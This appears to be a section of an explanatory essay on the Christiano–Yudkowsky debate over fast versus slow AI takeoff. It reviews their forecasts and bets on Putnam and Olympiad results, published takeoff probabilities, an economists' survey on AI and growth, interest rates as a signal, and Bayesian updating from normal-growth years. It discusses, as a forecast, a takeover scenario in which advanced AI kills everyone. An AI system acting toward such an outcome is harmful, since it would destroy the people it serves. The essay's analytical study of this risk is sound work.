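In a chat with Yudkowsky, Shulman said that "huge kinks in loss graphs" for automated programming or problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for university students, would persuade him he was living in Yudkowsky's world. Loss measures a model's errors, so a kink is a sudden change in how fast the errors fall. Shulman added that the kink had to come from a single discovery with far more impact than the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and not from spending more on training. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were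 much more likely on his view, though he didn't predict them within three years and thought the discovery might not have to be much bigger than the Transformer.

AI systems have since become very good at both tasks. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The best candidate for the discovery is training models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, and companies have since put far more computing power into the method. That short gap fits Christiano's picture of leading projects that stay close together. Because of the added computing power, Shulman's condition isn't clearly met, and companies publish too few loss graphs for outsiders to separate its effect from the discovery's.

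Yudkowsky said that the decisive technology might first do well on some unpopular task and improve much faster there, without producing a big jump on existing tasks. Researchers who watch the usual benchmarks could then miss it, which would make this kind of test harder.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one bet, a few months after the chats, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. The essay on their debate gives the deadline as "before 2025", but the terms they discussed included the 2025 contest. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42, enough for gold. If those results meet the detailed terms, they were at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who began undecided between the two would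 now give Yudkowsky's view at least a two-in-three chance of being right. That update is about how fast AI learns mathematics, and it applies to GDP only to the extent that one believes the same reasoning produced both forecasts.

### How likely did people think a fast takeoff was?

Several people have given probabilities, though not all of them defined "fast" by Christiano's four-year test.

| Whose estimate | Date | Definition | Chance of a fast takeoff |
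|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2021–22 | four-year test | about one in three |
| Kokotajlo | late 2021 | the intuitive sense of the word | 70% |
| Kokotajlo, in an update | soon after | four-year test | about 85% |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | spring 2022 | four-year test | about 31% |
| Christiano | 2023 | four-year test | 40–50% |

A commenter who compared Christiano's and Kokotajlo's estimates guessed that Yudkowsky would give 80% to a fast takeoff, 5% to a slow one and 15% to something else. Kokotajlo's figure rose when he switched to the GDP definition, because Rob Bensinger of MIRI had pointed out how much has to go right for output to double over four years. People have to build AI that is capable enough, and superintelligence must not follow within four years, with that AI's help or without it. Companies have to try a wide range of uses, and regulators have to let them.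 Bensinger, speaking for Yudkowsky, put the chance far below 30%, and Yudkowsky confirmed the summary.

Requiring a long list of conditions makes almost any outcome look unlikely. If six independent conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only 26%. But the conditions here aren't independent, since AI that is valuable enough to attract companies in every industry also gives governments a reason to permit it. The chance that they all hold is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances.

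The 2021 debate moved readers somewhat towards Yudkowsky. The Metaculus estimate for a slow takeoff fell by about four points, to 69%. In an informal poll on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

### What economists expect

Most economists accept neither view. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. They described three levels of AI ability in 2030 and asked respondents to forecast growth both overall and under each level. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

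- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate one, it does almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days.

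*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, reports that the median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual official forecasts. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and even in that scenario their median forecast was growth of 3.5%. Their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and even 7% is far below the 19% annual growth needed for GDP to double in four years.

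Neither side of the 2021 debate would expect the economy to grow by only 3.5% in a world where AI outperforms people at most things. Christiano would expect far faster growth, and Yudkowsky would expect everyone to be dead. The economists' reasons for low growth included slow adoption, work that still needs people, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and wars. Some of them thought double-digit growth couldn't last in a rich country because it never has. That history is weak evidence about the rapid scenario, which is also unprecedented.

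Karger and colleagues also found that long-run forecasts differed mainly because respondents disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Faster progress on benchmarks in 2027 would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement. Growth figures from a year in which AI was plainly in the rapid scenario would do much more, but they may come too late to be useful.

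### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

Investors have money at stake, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that their expectations should be visible in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die have less reason still. Lenders must then offer a higher rate to attract savings. The textbook version is

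*r* = *δ* + *θg* + *m*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *δ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of their consumption, *θ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *δ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 19% gives a rate of 20%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds five points.

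In January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

Long-term interest rates are less sensitive than the formula suggests if investors are unsure whether a takeoff will happen. Suppose investors think there is a probability *p* that within 30 years everyone will be either extremely rich or dead, and that a bond's payment in 30 years would then be worth almost nothing to its owner. They will pay a fraction *p* less for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

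| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 4.6 points |

The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about −0.5% at the end of 2021, 1.5% in January 2023 and 2.5% for much of 2025. The first and larger rise came mostly from the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation, and government borrowing and data centre construction also push rates up. If AI explained all of the second rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of a takeoff by about 25 percentage points. The effect of a 10% chance would be undetectable among movements of that size.

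Critics also dispute whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, a future dollar matters less. If it means goods that nobody can buy today, such as a drug that adds twenty healthy years, a future dollar may matter more, and people would save for it. Others doubt that people who expect a catastrophe would borrow and spend, since most would rather plan for the outcomes in which they survive.

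The economist Caleb Maresca has published models that predict opposite movements in interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households that expect transformative AI accept low returns on productive investments because being wealthy will matter so much later, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. In his newer model, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Long-term yields fall slightly, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

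Bond yields couldn't separate Yudkowsky's view from Christiano's even if the critics were wrong. The formula implies that investors would demand higher rates if they expected either the boom Christiano predicts or the extinction Yudkowsky predicts. Yields also measure only what investors believe, and Yudkowsky expects most people not to see extinction coming.

### What is a year of normal growth worth as evidence?

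Normal growth is likely on Yudkowsky's view, but it's also likely if AI turns out to matter little, or if a gradual boom is still some years away. The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration. The second column shows how strongly someone believes each story at first, and the third shows how likely a year with ordinary growth and no takeoff would be if that story were true. The fourth and fifth columns apply Bayes' rule by multiplying belief by likelihood for each story, then dividing by the total so that the beliefs again add up to 100%.

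| Story | Belief at first | Chance of a normal year | Belief after one normal year | Belief after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat growth, then a takeoff that could come any year | 20% | 80% | 18% | 9% |
| A gradual boom that could start any year | 20% | 70% | 16% | 5% |
| A gradual boom that starts more than five years from now | 20% | 100% | 22% | 29% |
| AI has modest effects and there is no takeoff | 40% | 100% | 44% | 57% |

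After one normal year, the flat-growth story becomes slightly less likely, because it implied a 20% chance of a takeoff during that year. Five normal years double the odds of flat growth against an early boom, but both become less likely relative to the two stories in which little was due to happen yet. Each normal year is therefore mild evidence against the combination of Yudkowsky's view and a near date for takeoff.

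Christiano argued in early 2023 that AI revenue is more informative. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to start in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion in annual revenue from general AI, then each step that passes without a takeoff is evidence against a fast one. Revenue of about $1 billion had passed two of the steps, which multiplies the odds of a slow takeoff by 1.5. OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to earn about $135 billion a year between them, which raises the multiple to about 3.2.

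One critic replied that expecting a fast takeoff implies no particular forecast for AI that isn't yet general, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't imply a half-life for tritium. He thought it had always been obvious that such AI could earn at least $1 billion a year, since translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry. If the revenue range begins at $1 billion, today's revenue multiplies the odds in favour of the slow view by 2.1, but if it begins at $100 billion, by only 1.07. Christiano accepted that evidence of this kind can only favour the slow side until a takeoff happens. He compared it to a dispute between someone who says the world will end on a fixed date and someone who says it could end at any time before then, in which each day that passes favours the first person.

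A year of normal growth would be much stronger evidence if AI were already doing nearly all the work of AI research. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of seeing both in a given year is 30% on the flat-growth story, 5% if a gradual boom could start any year, 2% if the boom is far off, and 5% if AI has modest effects. Starting from the same beliefs as before, the probability of the flat-growth story would rise from 20% to 64%.

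The last of those four figures is the most doubtful. Many economists in the survey think extremely capable AI could coexist with nearly ordinary growth, and they don't expect a takeoff to follow. If the figure is 15% instead of 5%, the flat-growth story reaches only 45%, the same as the story in which AI has modest effects.
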